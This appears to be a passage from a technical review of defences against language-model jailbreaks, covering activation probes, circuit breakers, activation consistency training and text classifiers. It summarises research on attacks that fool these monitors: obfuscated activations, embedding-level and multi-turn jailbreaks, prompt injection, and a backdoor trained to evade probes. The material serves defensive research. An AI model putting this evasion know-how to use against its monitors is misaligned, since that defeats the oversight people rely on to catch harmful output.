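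A probe can also keep running after the reply begins. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that jailbroken models sometimes add a safety disclaimer after harmful content, and takes this as a sign that they still represent the content as harmful. This is weak evidence by itself, since a model may have learned to attach disclaimers to certain topics. By the time the disclaimer appears, an output classifier also has harmful text to check.

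### Models that flag a question and still answer it

A model's stated judgement of harm can also conflict with its behaviour. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark for systems that detect misuse. They also asked general-purpose models whether prompts were harmful, and separately had them answer the same prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgement and behaviour conflicted on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than 50%. The researchers' post about the work, which has the same title, also reports more than 50% for Grok-2.

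The paper's abstract overstates what was measured when it presents these figures as the rate at which models answer questions that they correctly identify as harmful. The figures also include prompts that a model called harmless and then refused. Some test questions were borderline, such as where to find a free copy of Photoshop. A model that must choose between "harmful" and "benign" might call that question harmful and still give an acceptable answer.

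The conflict fits Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal, but it doesn't show that a probe would work. A model processes different text when it is asked to judge a prompt than when it answers one, so it may detect the harm only when asked to judge.

Asking the question produced a good text classifier by the standards of early 2025. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both plain and disguised harmful prompts and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones, although it had an advantage because it helped label the data. LLM Guard, a specialised detector, caught almost none of the plain harmful questions. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 newer systems and found that the best specialised classifiers now match the best general models on plain harmful content, where both catch 93% to 96%. General models still had higher median detection rates on three of four jailbreak datasets.

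### Probes that predict jailbreak success

A probe could predict whether a jailbreak will work instead of detecting harm. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They ran the attempts on five open models, and an automated grader labelled each reply. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model replied.

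The researchers balanced the data so that half the attempts had succeeded and guessing would score 50%. Probes that averaged activations across all layers predicted success with more than 80% accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B. They were at least 70% accurate on Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. These tests used new attempts made with attack methods that were also in the training data.

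Kirch and colleagues tested probes on unfamiliar attacks by holding out each of the ten most successful methods in turn and training on the other nine. Accuracy on the held-out method was often worse than guessing. The average for a model was typically below 70%, and few probes exceeded 80%. The exception was Ministral, which the paper describes as having no explicit safety training and whose probes transferred consistently better.

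The researchers also shifted the models' activations along the probe directions for success or failure, which made the models more or less likely to comply. These directions therefore affect behaviour, but they differed between attack methods, so a company's success probe may work well against older jailbreaks and fail on a new one.

### Recall on attacks that worked

Few studies measure harm probes only on jailbreaks that succeeded. Zhao and colleagues did so with a simple detector called Latent Guard. It checks whether the activations at the end of a request are closer to the average for 100 harmful examples or for 100 harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a text classifier, on prompts that had jailbroken each protected model.

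The paper gives each detector's recall but not how many attacks both missed. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest values for that number that the recall figures allow. If one detector misses 35% of attacks and the other misses 93.2%, between 28.2% and 35% of attacks get past both.

| Protected model | Attack | Recall of Latent Guard | Recall of Llama Guard 3 | Missed by both |
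|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Suffix | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Persuasion | 41.6% | 0% | 58.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | Template | 100% | 76% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Suffix | 91% | 99.2% | 0–0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Persuasion | 65% | 6.8% | 28.2–35% |
| Llama-3-8B | Template | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Suffix | 100% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | Persuasion | 75% | 17.8% | 7.2–25% |
| Qwen2-7B | Template | 53.5% | 91.4% | 0–8.6% |

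The probe and text classifier together would have missed at most 8.6% of the successful attacks that used suffixes or templates. Both detectors did much worse on persuasion prompts, and on Llama-2 more than half of the successful ones got past the pair. Neither detector had access to the model's replies, so an output classifier might still have caught some of these attacks.

The comparison does not set Latent Guard and Llama Guard to the same false positive rate. On harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, Latent Guard flagged between 0% and 21.5%, depending on the model, while Llama Guard flagged between 15.6% and 50%. Those prompts are unusually difficult, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary traffic.

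In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) also analyzed only successful attacks. From about 10,000 attempts, they kept only cases in which the model refused the original request but answered the disguised version. This left 378 pairs for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B.

Some attention heads in the early layers became much less active under attack, and suppressing just a few of them made the model answer requests it normally refused. Other heads, in the middle layers, stayed active even when the attack worked. The researchers measured this activity along Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so in these models part of that signal remained even when they failed to refuse. A detector that combined many such signals performed competitively on general safety benchmarks. But a signal that stays high on average can still fall below a probe's threshold on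 many individual attacks.

The most direct measurement is less encouraging. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak templates. The templates raised the number of harmful replies from 5 to 27. They then examined a harm score based on the model's attention patterns, which they had trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

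At a threshold that flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts, the score blocked 31 of the 73 disguised requests that failed (42.5%) but only 4 of the 27 that worked (14.8%). At a looser threshold that flagged 11.1% of harmless prompts, it blocked 59 of the requests that failed and 8 of those that worked (30%). Its overall recall at that threshold was 67%, more than double its recall on the requests that worked.

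The score therefore tended to rank successful attacks as less harmful than failed ones. Its AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.22, where guessing would give 0.5. Blocking by score still removed about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking at the same false positive rate.

The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 27 successes. The 95% interval for the gap between 42.5% and 14.8% runs from about 9 to 45 percentage points. A second automated judge labeled only 14 of the 27 replies as harmful, but the AUROC with those labels was again 0.22. The result was weaker across seven stronger attack methods and two judges, with the AUROC clearly below 0.5 in six of 14 comparisons and clearly above it in none.

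Luo and colleagues suggest that jailbreak templates may weaken the features that a harm score uses while separately changing whether the model complies, but they leave the cause open. Alternatively, the score may partly track refusal, since it measures attention from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates. The reversal also appeared among harmful requests without a template, although the model answered only five of those.

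The same internal features still contained the information needed to catch the successful attacks. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on them to predict which attacks would succeed, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93, and 0.875 on a family of templates it had not seen. This transfer is better than Kirch and colleagues found, probably because templates resemble each other more than attack methods do. On WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreaks, the AUROC fell to 0.725.

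For pairing, the most useful comparison is with Llama Guard 3, which read the same prompts as text. Its AUROC for separating attacks that worked from attacks that failed was 0.507, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, of which 133 worked, its AUROC was 0.625, compared with 0.359 for the attention-based score. Llama Guard 3 also supplied the main labels for which replies were harmful, which may have inflated its results.

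## Circuit breakers and the text filter behind them

Training a model to refuse does not remove its ability to write the harmful answer, so a jailbreak only has to get past the refusal. A circuit breaker changes the model's activations so that a harmful answer, once started, turns into nonsense or a refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that this should work even against new attacks, because every successful attack has to put the model in a state where it can write the harmful answer.

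### How the training works

The method uses two sets of texts. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and harmful answers, which the researchers generated with a language model that had no safety restrictions. The retain set contains texts that the model should process as before, including ordinary conversations and XSTest. For Llama-3-8B, which already refused most harmful requests, the retain set also included refusals.

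The activations behind harmful answers are harder to collect from a model that refuses well, because a harmful request tends to trigger a refusal instead. Zou and colleagues got around this by removing the requests from the data and keeping only the harmful answers.

Training starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other learns through small matrices added to its layers. Both copies read the same text, and the training compares their activations at two layers. For a harmful text x, the loss is

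L(harmful) = max(0, cos(h_old(x), h_new(x)))

Here h_old is the frozen copy's activation, h_new is the trained copy's, and cos is the cosine similarity between them. If the old activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96, so the loss is high. If training turns the new activation to (4, −3), the two are at right angles and the loss is zero. Turning it further doesn't lower the loss, because the formula treats negative cosines as zero.

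For a text y from the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

L(retain) = ‖h_old(y) − h_new(y)‖

This loss grows when training disturbs the activations on ordinary text. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two, with all the weight on the harmful-text loss at first and equal weights by the end. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

The finished model needs no separate classifier, threshold or extra computation. It also still refuses in the ordinary way. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, put five harmful requests directly to the circuit-broken Llama-3. It refused four in normal sentences and answered the fifth with a few repeated words followed by meaningless characters.

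### The results first claimed

Zou and colleagues tested two models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks. The ten test settings were the plain request and nine kinds of attack. In one attack, the attacker could change the numbers the model receives in place of words.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
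| Average attack success, ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Attack success with embedding-level access | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Refusals on harmless WildChat requests | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| MT-Bench, a test of following instructions | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The models lost almost none of their ability on standard tests, but Llama-3 refused about 31 of 500 harmless requests, up from 11.

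Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with probes that were trained on the same texts and stopped a reply at the first token they flagged. They set the probes to refuse about as much harmless traffic as the circuit-broken models did. Across five settings, the average attack success rate on Llama-3 was 32.6% with no added defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the probes, so these results probably overstate how well the probes work. The researchers suggested using probes and circuit breakers together but gave no results for the combination.

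The researchers also trained separate models with circuit breakers on six categories of harm. Each model was best protected against harm in its own category, and protection carried over to other categories less well from narrow categories such as cybercrime than from broad ones.

### How the claims held up

The result for embedding-level access was the first to be overturned. An attacker with this access can replace each token's embedding, the list of numbers that enters the first layer, with any numbers, including ones that match no word. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted the low success rates because attacks with this much freedom almost always succeed in other areas of machine learning.

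Their improved attack succeeded on 57.2% of requests against the circuit-broken Mistral and 51.7% against Llama-3. When they scored 20 replies to each request and counted any harmful one as a success, both rates reached 100%. These results show that this kind of attacker can do far more than the original test indicated. They don't show that circuit breakers make a model weaker, because the attack also succeeded every time against three ordinary models.

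Such an attacker has to run the model on their own computer, where they can leave out any text filter the developer would have used. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat unrealistically strong for proprietary models and relevant mainly to open ones. Multi-turn conversations are a more serious problem for a company that serves its model over the internet, because an attacker needs only black-box access to use them.

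Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft chose ten harmful objectives and had an automated attacker pursue each one in 20 conversations of up to ten turns. The attacker worked toward the objective gradually instead of stating it at the start. It succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit-broken Llama-3 and 64.2% of the time against the original.

The paper contrasts the 54.2% with the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues reported, but the two figures come from different tasks and judges. Comparing each with its own baseline is fairer. Circuit breakers cut the success rate by about 90% in the original tests and by about 16% in the multi-turn tests.

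Even the 16% figure is uncertain. With 20 conversations per objective, every success rate should be a multiple of 5%, but the published rates include 7.1% and 94.4%, so some conversations were apparently left out. The rates for the circuit-broken model are consistent with 83 successes in 153 conversations. In samples of that size, chance could produce a gap of ten percentage points.

One likely reason for the failure is that the circuit breaker training used single exchanges. Bullwinkel and colleagues had the models process the same harmful reply twice, once after the full conversation and once after a direct request for the harmful content. In plots, the activations resembled those for harmful training examples after the direct request, but mostly resembled those for harmless ones after the conversation. The researchers' probes also classified most of the activations after the conversation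 as harmless. An output classifier given only the reply would have scored it the same both times.

### What a text classifier would have caught

Each of these studies used a judge that reads text. Zou and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned language model with 13 billion parameters, and checked its classifications by hand. Schwinn and Geisler used the same classifier and checked a small sample. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a language model with written criteria for each objective. A reply counted as a success only if the judge recognised it as harmful, so every success was detectable by at least one text classifier.

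This suggests that an output classifier would have stopped many of them. It doesn't measure a real filter's recall, because the judge's recall on the counted successes is 100% by definition. Any harmful reply the judge missed counted as a failed attack. Schwinn and Geisler found three such replies when they checked 20 that the HarmBench classifier had labeled harmless.

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) compared the HarmBench classifier with human labels on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies. The classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. The harmless replies came from a collection for testing judges, so the rate on everyday traffic could be much lower, but a company would probably still have to raise the threshold before using the classifier to block replies. The classifier would then miss more harmful replies, so the share of multi-turn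 attacks that get past both safeguards would probably be higher than the roughly 6.5% obtained by multiplying the 54.2% success rate by the 12% miss rate.

Judges can also score harmless replies as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), whose corresponding author is Schwinn, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that the automated judge StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. The paper swaps the two percentages, but its statement that labels became rarer as the harm increased fits the counts.

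The study then tested four other judges, including HarmBench's, and found that on average they did little better than chance at separating the harmful replies from the harmless ones. The judges may do better on other replies, because the harmless ones in this set were unusually hard: one judge had already wrongly flagged them. Also, none of the models in the study had circuit breakers. Still, the result suggests that some reported jailbreaks are harmless, especially when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, it has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 independent harmless replies.

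This is probably a minor problem for Schwinn and Geisler's 100%. They checked 20 of the replies the judge had labeled harmful and found one mistake, and the attack had produced other replies to the same request that were harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated scorer's results did not always match their definition of a successful jailbreak. They therefore carried out five conversations by hand for their study of activations, but the 54.2% still depends on the scorer.

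A judge also has information that a deployed filter lacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their scorer the attacker's objective and a list of features to look for. A filter on a real service receives only the reply, or the reply with a conversation that may have begun innocently. One of the ten objectives was a phishing email urging the recipient to follow a particular link, and the criteria required the email to look legitimate. The attack met this objective 75% of the time against the circuit-broken model. An output classifier would receive a polite email with a link, much like the emails that companies write every day. Instructions for making a weapon would be much easier to recognise as harmful without the request.

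The attackers in these studies also had no filter to get past, so they had no reason to disguise the replies. Eiras and colleagues show that disguise could make a filter miss many more harmful replies. When they rewrote the replies in a different style, without trying to fool anyone, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to as much as 36%, although human labels hardly changed. They then altered the replies to fool automated judges. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of four judges with a miss rate of 2%, missed every harmful reply. The HarmBench classifier held up better at first, but one kind of alteration eventually raised its miss rate to 94%.

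Eiras and colleagues edited the replies directly, whereas a real attacker would have to get the protected model to write the altered version. They think this is likely to be feasible for at least some models. Circuit breakers might make it harder, since the model would have to produce a longer or stranger answer without triggering them, but these experiments don't test that.

### The missing test

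No published study appears to have put an output classifier behind a circuit-broken model and attacked the two together. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combines circuit breakers with filtering, but it filters the model's training data, not its replies. Adding circuit breakers to a model trained on filtered data made it more resistant to attacks on its activations. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, none of which was a circuit breaker.

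They also repeated their tests on Llama-2, which refuses more reliably than their main model, but attacks succeeded too rarely to give a precise baseline for comparing safeguards. The same could happen with a circuit-broken model. At a success rate of 3.8%, 1,000 attacks would produce only about 38 harmful replies for testing the classifier, though multi-turn attacks would produce far more.

Such a test would also need people to label a sample of all the replies, including those the judge marked harmless. Some replies may be only partly harmful. Zou and colleagues describe a prompt where the circuit breaker took effect only after the reply had begun, so a classifier might receive a harmful opening followed by nonsense. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how much useful information came before the nonsense.

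### Activation consistency training

Circuit breakers train a model to push its activations on harmful text away from their original values. Activation consistency training, a more recent method, instead trains the model to make its activations for a disguised request match those for the same request in plain words. If the model refuses the plain request, it should then refuse the disguised one too.

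Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied the method to five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A frozen copy of the model reads the plain request, and the copy in training reads the disguised version. The loss is

L = Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_old(plain)‖²

where the sum runs over every layer and over the last few tokens that the two prompts share. There are usually about six of these, and they are mostly the markers that end the user's turn and open the reply. This is the region where Zhao and colleagues found that much of the decision to refuse forms. A second loss keeps activations on harmless prompts close to their original values. Each model needed only about 100 pairs of harmful requests, and the method requires no examples of harmful answers.

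The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, rewarding the attacker when its attacks worked. Each attacker saw the model's replies and a harm score for each reply, but not the model's weights. It had 40 attempts at each harmful request and succeeded if any one of them worked. The table compares activation consistency training with a version that trains the model's written output instead. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

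| Model | Attack success, no added defence | Attack success, output training | Attack success, activation training | Change in MMLU score, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | −7.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | −5.3 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | −3.5 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | −2.7 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | −5.8 points |

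These are strong results against an attacker that adapts to the defence, which is a harder test than most in the original circuit breaker paper. However, output training reduced capabilities more, lowering MMLU scores by up to 2.4 points, while Zou and colleagues reported losses of less than 1% on their own capability tests.

The same judge, StrongREJECT, rewarded the attacker during training and scored the final results. An attacker trained this way may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so a high success rate could partly reflect replies that only look harmful. The rates near zero would be misleading only if the judge had instead missed harmful replies.

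The method did much worse against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is processing for someone else. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 37% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 91% to 100% without the defence. Another table in the same paper gives the worst case as 100%.

The paper also compares activation consistency training with a text-level safeguard against standard injection attacks on Qwen3-8B. The safeguard, a language model that checked the input for injected instructions, flagged 21% to 32% of the attacks on three benchmarks. Activation consistency training cut the attacks' success rate on the same benchmarks from 46–72% to less than 3%. The safeguard was only a prompted 8-billion-parameter model, and the paper reports the two defences separately, so it is unclear whether the safeguard would have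 caught any of the attacks that still succeeded after training.

Shah and colleagues also found that in Qwen3-8B, much of the training's protective effect came from shifting the activations along one direction at each layer. When they reversed that shift, the defended model complied with most of the jailbreaks. The result was similar in the smaller Qwen model but less clear in the other three. Anyone with the weights could therefore probably undo the defence in some models, but the researchers did not test white-box attacks.

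## The Llama-3 experiments on harmful answers with inconspicuous activations

Probes and circuit breakers both rely on a model's activations being recognisably different when it produces a harmful answer. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, tested this assumption, mostly on Llama-3-8B. They searched for inputs that made the model give a harmful answer while its activations looked harmless to a monitor, and called such activations obfuscated. Activations are obfuscated only relative to a particular monitor, so another monitor might still flag activations that fool a linear probe.

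It was not obvious that any inputs would produce harmful answers with inconspicuous activations. If a model could write harmful answers only when its activations pointed along one particular direction, a linear probe for that direction would catch every attack, because any input that fooled the probe would also prevent the harmful answer. But if many different activations can lead to the same harmful answer, a monitor has to cover all of them.

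### The monitors and their training data

Some monitors read only the last token of the prompt, and others read every token of the reply. Most covered several layers and averaged their scores over layers and tokens.

Bailey and colleagues trained three main kinds of probe. A mean-difference probe uses the vector from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one, much as Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction. A logistic-regression probe is the linear probe with fitted weights described earlier. A neural-network probe has one hidden layer of 64 units, so it can learn a curved boundary between harmful and harmless activations.

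Anomaly detectors learn only from harmless text and flag anything unusual. The simplest one calculates the average μ and the covariance Σ of harmless activations, then gives a new activation h the score

score(h) = (1/d) (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where d is the number of values in h. This is a squared distance from the average, and it gives more weight to directions in which harmless activations rarely vary. Such a detector needs no examples of harm, so in principle it could catch attacks that nobody has thought of.

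The study also used sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list, in this case about 16,000 per layer. Researchers can often link a feature to a recognisable topic, such as database code, and use it as a detector without training a probe.

The harmful training examples for the harmfulness probes were requests and answers from Zou and colleagues' circuit breaker dataset. The harmless examples were ordinary conversations and XSTest prompts, with answers from Llama-3. None of the training examples were jailbreaks.

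The main measure was recall at a false positive rate of 1%. A company can set the threshold for this rate using only harmless traffic, without knowing what attacks will look like. Bailey and colleagues argue that most products couldn't use a monitor that rejects 10% of harmless requests, and that many would need a rate below 1%.

### Ordinary jailbreaks

The researchers first tested the probes on seven kinds of existing jailbreak. They kept only successful attempts, where StrongREJECT, the automated judge, had scored the reply as harmful. The table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate.

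| Kind of jailbreak | Linear probe, prompt | Neural probe, prompt | Linear probe, reply | Neural probe, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated suffix | 92% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Request rewritten by a language model | 64% | 83% | 95% | 97% |
| Computer-evolved template | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Many examples in the prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 76% | 87% | 90% | 91% |
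| Reply started by another model | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Miscellaneous | 59% | 66% | 88% | 90% |
| Average | 84% | 90% | 95% | 96% |

Mean-difference probes did much worse, with average recall of 40% on prompts and 72% on replies. The better prompt probes did worst on rewritten requests and on the miscellaneous group, which included requests in less common languages. Applying probes to the replies closed most of the gap.

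The reply probes must have detected something other than who wrote the text. They could have learned to rely on authorship, because Llama-3 wrote the harmless training answers but not the harmful ones. But Llama-3 also wrote most of the jailbroken replies in the test, and the probes still caught about 95% of them.

These results are far better than the 14.8% recall that Luo and colleagues found on successful jailbreaks, although Luo's team tested a different kind of detector on a small sample. The harmless texts that Bailey and colleagues used to set the threshold may also have been easier to distinguish from jailbreaks. Still, the results show that a probe can often catch an attack that the model fails to refuse, if the attacker isn't trying to fool the probe.

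### Attacks that also fooled the monitor

The researchers next looked for suffixes that would both make the model answer a harmful request and lower the monitor's score. In the strongest attack, the attacker had white-box access and could add input vectors that matched no word, as in Schwinn and Geisler's attacks on circuit breakers. Each suffix had to work on many requests, including some not used in the search.

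These attacks often reduced a probe's recall from 100% to 0%, while about 90% of the jailbreaks still worked. Suffixes of the same kind designed only to jailbreak the model usually set off the probes, so the unusual input alone doesn't explain the drop in recall.

The attacker could control the scores in great detail. In one demonstration, the model generated instructions for smuggling a bomb through airport security while the monitor's scores, plotted by token and layer, formed a QR code that linked to the paper's website.

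Attacks made of real text were weaker. For these attacks, the researchers searched for a separate suffix for each of 20 harmful requests, using grey-box access to the model's output probabilities and the probe's score. The suffixes lowered the recall of every probe, but they jailbroke the model less often and did not completely fool the probes that read the reply.

The rates for the text attacks are uncertain because each of the 20 requests counts for five percentage points. A probe that caught none of the 20 attacks could still have a true recall of up to about 14%.

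The researchers also looked for a universal text suffix that would work on many requests but did not find one, so an attacker would have to repeat the search for each question. They did not test black-box attackers, such as ordinary customers, but they suggest that future work could check whether attacks developed with full access to one model also work on others.

The results therefore contradict Anthropic's claim that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than output, at least for an attacker who can feed arbitrary numbers into the model. The claim may still be partly right for customers who can only type text. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) argues that attacks that replace words with numbers may be too severe a test of a monitor, while failure to find a text attack may only mean that the search was too weak.

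### Transfer between monitors

An attack developed against one monitor often evaded others. Attacks on the logistic-regression probe, for example, also evaded the neural one. Attacks on probes that read the reply also evaded probes that read the prompt, but attacks on prompt probes did not evade reply probes. One likely reason is that a prompt probe reads a single token, while a reply probe gets new evidence with every harmful word.

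Attacks on probes did not fool anomaly detectors, but attacks on an anomaly detector fooled the prompt probes, which the attacker had not targeted.

The two-number probe from the first section, with weights (2, −1) and offset −1, illustrates why this might happen. Suppose harmless activations cluster around (0.5, 1). An attacker who only has to fool the probe might move a harmful activation to (−3, 5). The probe's raw score is then −6 − 5 − 1 = −12, well on the harmless side, but the point is 5.3 units from the centre of the cluster, so an anomaly detector would flag it. An attacker who also has to fool the anomaly detector might instead move the activation to (0.6, 1.2), which is only about 0.2 units from the centre and has a raw score of −1, the same as a typical harmless prompt.

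Bailey and colleagues call this geometric explanation speculative, but it fits their results. It also means that the overlap between two monitors' misses depends on which one the attacker targets. The anomaly detector is a useful backup when the attacker targets the probe, but the prompt probe may add nothing when the target is the anomaly detector.

The researchers saw a similar pattern when the attacker controlled the model's training. The attacker gave Llama-3 a backdoor, which made it answer harmful requests only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The defender then trained new monitors on the finished model, so the attacker never had access to them. Training the model to evade anomaly detectors also hid the backdoor from prompt probes, but only partly from reply probes.

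When the attacker trained the model to evade both anomaly detectors and probes, the model fooled all the monitors it had been trained against and some others. The exception was TED, a detector that tracks how an input's activations change from layer to layer. The version of TED applied to the reply even did better after the attack. The researchers had not attacked TED directly because its score does not vary smoothly enough for their method, but they expect that a suitable approximation would make it vulnerable too. The backdoor trigger still worked 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary backdoor.

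*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) reports more encouraging results for combining internal monitors. When a model evaded one type of detector, another type often became more accurate. For Llama-3, one linear detector's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 100% under attack. A combination of detectors averaged 89.8% accuracy against adaptive attacks, while the comparison methods fell below 10%. This fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that attacks on probes leave anomaly detectors working. But the 89.8% is accuracy, not recall at a 1% false positive rate, so it doesn't show how many attacks the combination would catch at a usable threshold.

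### Retraining the probe on past attacks

A company could respond to an attack by adding it to the probe's training data. Bailey and colleagues tested this over repeated rounds. In each round, an attacker found a new suffix of numbers that fooled the current probe, and a defender then retrained the probe on that attack and all earlier ones.

The defender could always reach perfect recall on past attacks, but after more than 70 rounds the attacker was still finding new suffixes that worked. In plots of the activations, successive attacks moved around within the cluster of harmless activations.

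Bailey and colleagues tried this with two kinds of prompt probe. Attacks against the neural probe kept jailbreaking the model at a high rate. The other kind was a collection of mean-difference probes, to which the defender added a new direction each round. The success rate against it varied widely and seemed to settle at around 50%. The researchers suspect that this rate was lower because searches happened to fail, not because the probes really differed.

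They conclude that a model can represent harm in many ways, probably more than the 70 or so directions the defender collected. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction may therefore describe how a model usually represents harm without covering every way it could. However, these attacks used arbitrary numbers, which can produce activations that no text would. An attacker limited to typing may be able to reach far fewer harmful states.

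The researchers say they can't rule out that the defender would eventually have won, although they found no clear sign of improvement. They did not repeat the experiment with probes that read the reply, which had been harder to fool throughout.

Each direction added to the collection of probes also made harmless text more likely to score high, because the collection used the highest score from any of its directions. Keeping the false positive rate at 1% may then require a higher threshold, which makes new attacks easier to miss.

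Another approach is to train the model to be easier to monitor. Bailey and colleagues repeatedly attacked a fixed linear probe, then adjusted Llama-3's weights until the probe again recognised the attacks. On the original model, an attack took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to reach a 95% jailbreak rate while reducing the probe's recall to zero. On the retrained model, an attack that ran for about ten hours still reduced recall to zero, but it jailbroke the model on only 35% of requests. The researchers think an attacker could raise this rate with more effort. The retraining did not make the probe reliable, but attacks needed more computation, which could help against attackers with limited resources.

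### Attacks on circuit-broken models

Zou and colleagues proposed using circuit breakers and probes together, but Bailey and colleagues' experiments on the circuit-broken version of Llama-3 suggest that the two share some weaknesses.

The researchers first searched for a suffix of numbers that would jailbreak the model, without trying to fool any monitor. It worked on 95% of harmful requests. They then tested monitors trained in the usual way on the circuit-broken model, and many of them caught few or none of the attacks. On the original Llama-3, the probes had usually detected similar attacks.

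Bailey and colleagues suggest that a circuit breaker contains something like a harm detector, since it has to distinguish harmful activations from harmless ones before it can scramble the harmful ones. An attack may get past the circuit breaker by making harmful activations look harmless, which would also get it past the probes, even if the attacker wasn't targeting them.

Two kinds of monitor performed better than the others. The anomaly detector that read the prompt did better on the circuit-broken model than on the original, probably because circuit breaker training makes harmful activations more unusual. Probes that read the reply also kept most of their recall at the 1% threshold, although their scores for harmful replies fell much closer to those for harmless text. When the researchers deliberately tried to fool the monitors, they fooled all of them while still jailbreaking the model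 more than 75% of the time.

The pattern was much the same in a Llama-3 model that had gone through latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its activations. Attacks that tried to fool its monitors succeeded, with a jailbreak rate of over 60%.

### The loss of correctness on SQL tasks

StrongREJECT rates whether a reply seems harmful and helpful, but it doesn't test whether the instructions would work. To measure output quality more objectively, Bailey and colleagues switched to a harmless task. They had Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, write SQL, the language programs use to query databases, and used the monitors to detect SQL instead of harm.

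The experiments tested four monitors: 30 hand-picked sparse autoencoder features per layer, a linear probe trained on all the features, and linear and neural probes trained directly on the activations. Suffixes of numbers reduced each monitor's recall to nearly zero, and almost all the replies still contained SQL.

The feature-based monitor's recall could also depend heavily on the exact threshold. On SQL replies without an attack, it caught none at a false positive rate of 1% and all of them at 2%, though the paper's appendix gives its recall at 1% as 91%.

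The researchers then ran the model's code for 210 questions on a real database and compared the results with the correct answers. To make hiding harder, they increased how many of the model's 26 layers the monitors covered. The more layers the monitors covered, the fewer questions the model answered correctly under attack. This held for all four monitors, with the 95% intervals for the correlation between the number of layers and correct answers all falling between −0.92 and −0.57. The drop was slightly steeper for the monitors based on sparse autoencoders.

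The model could therefore write recognisable SQL from many different internal states, but fewer of those states led to correct code. If the same holds for dangerous technical questions, an attacker who evades the probe may get an answer that looks right but contains mistakes. Probes would then be useful even when they fail to flag an attack, and the 90% jailbreak rate would overstate how much useful help the attacker gets.

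This evidence comes from one small model and one task, so the effect may not hold for harmful requests or larger models. The loss in performance may also depend on how the attacker hides the activations. In *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to evade probes the models had never encountered, with little loss on standard benchmarks.

Bailey and colleagues found another limit when they tried to make activations almost perpendicular to their usual values without changing the model's behaviour. The model's output became mostly incoherent before the cosine similarity fell to about 0.3, the similarity between activations on unrelated prompts. Even an attacker who can insert arbitrary numbers therefore can't freely choose both the activations and the behaviour, although a better search might get further.

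### What a text classifier could have read

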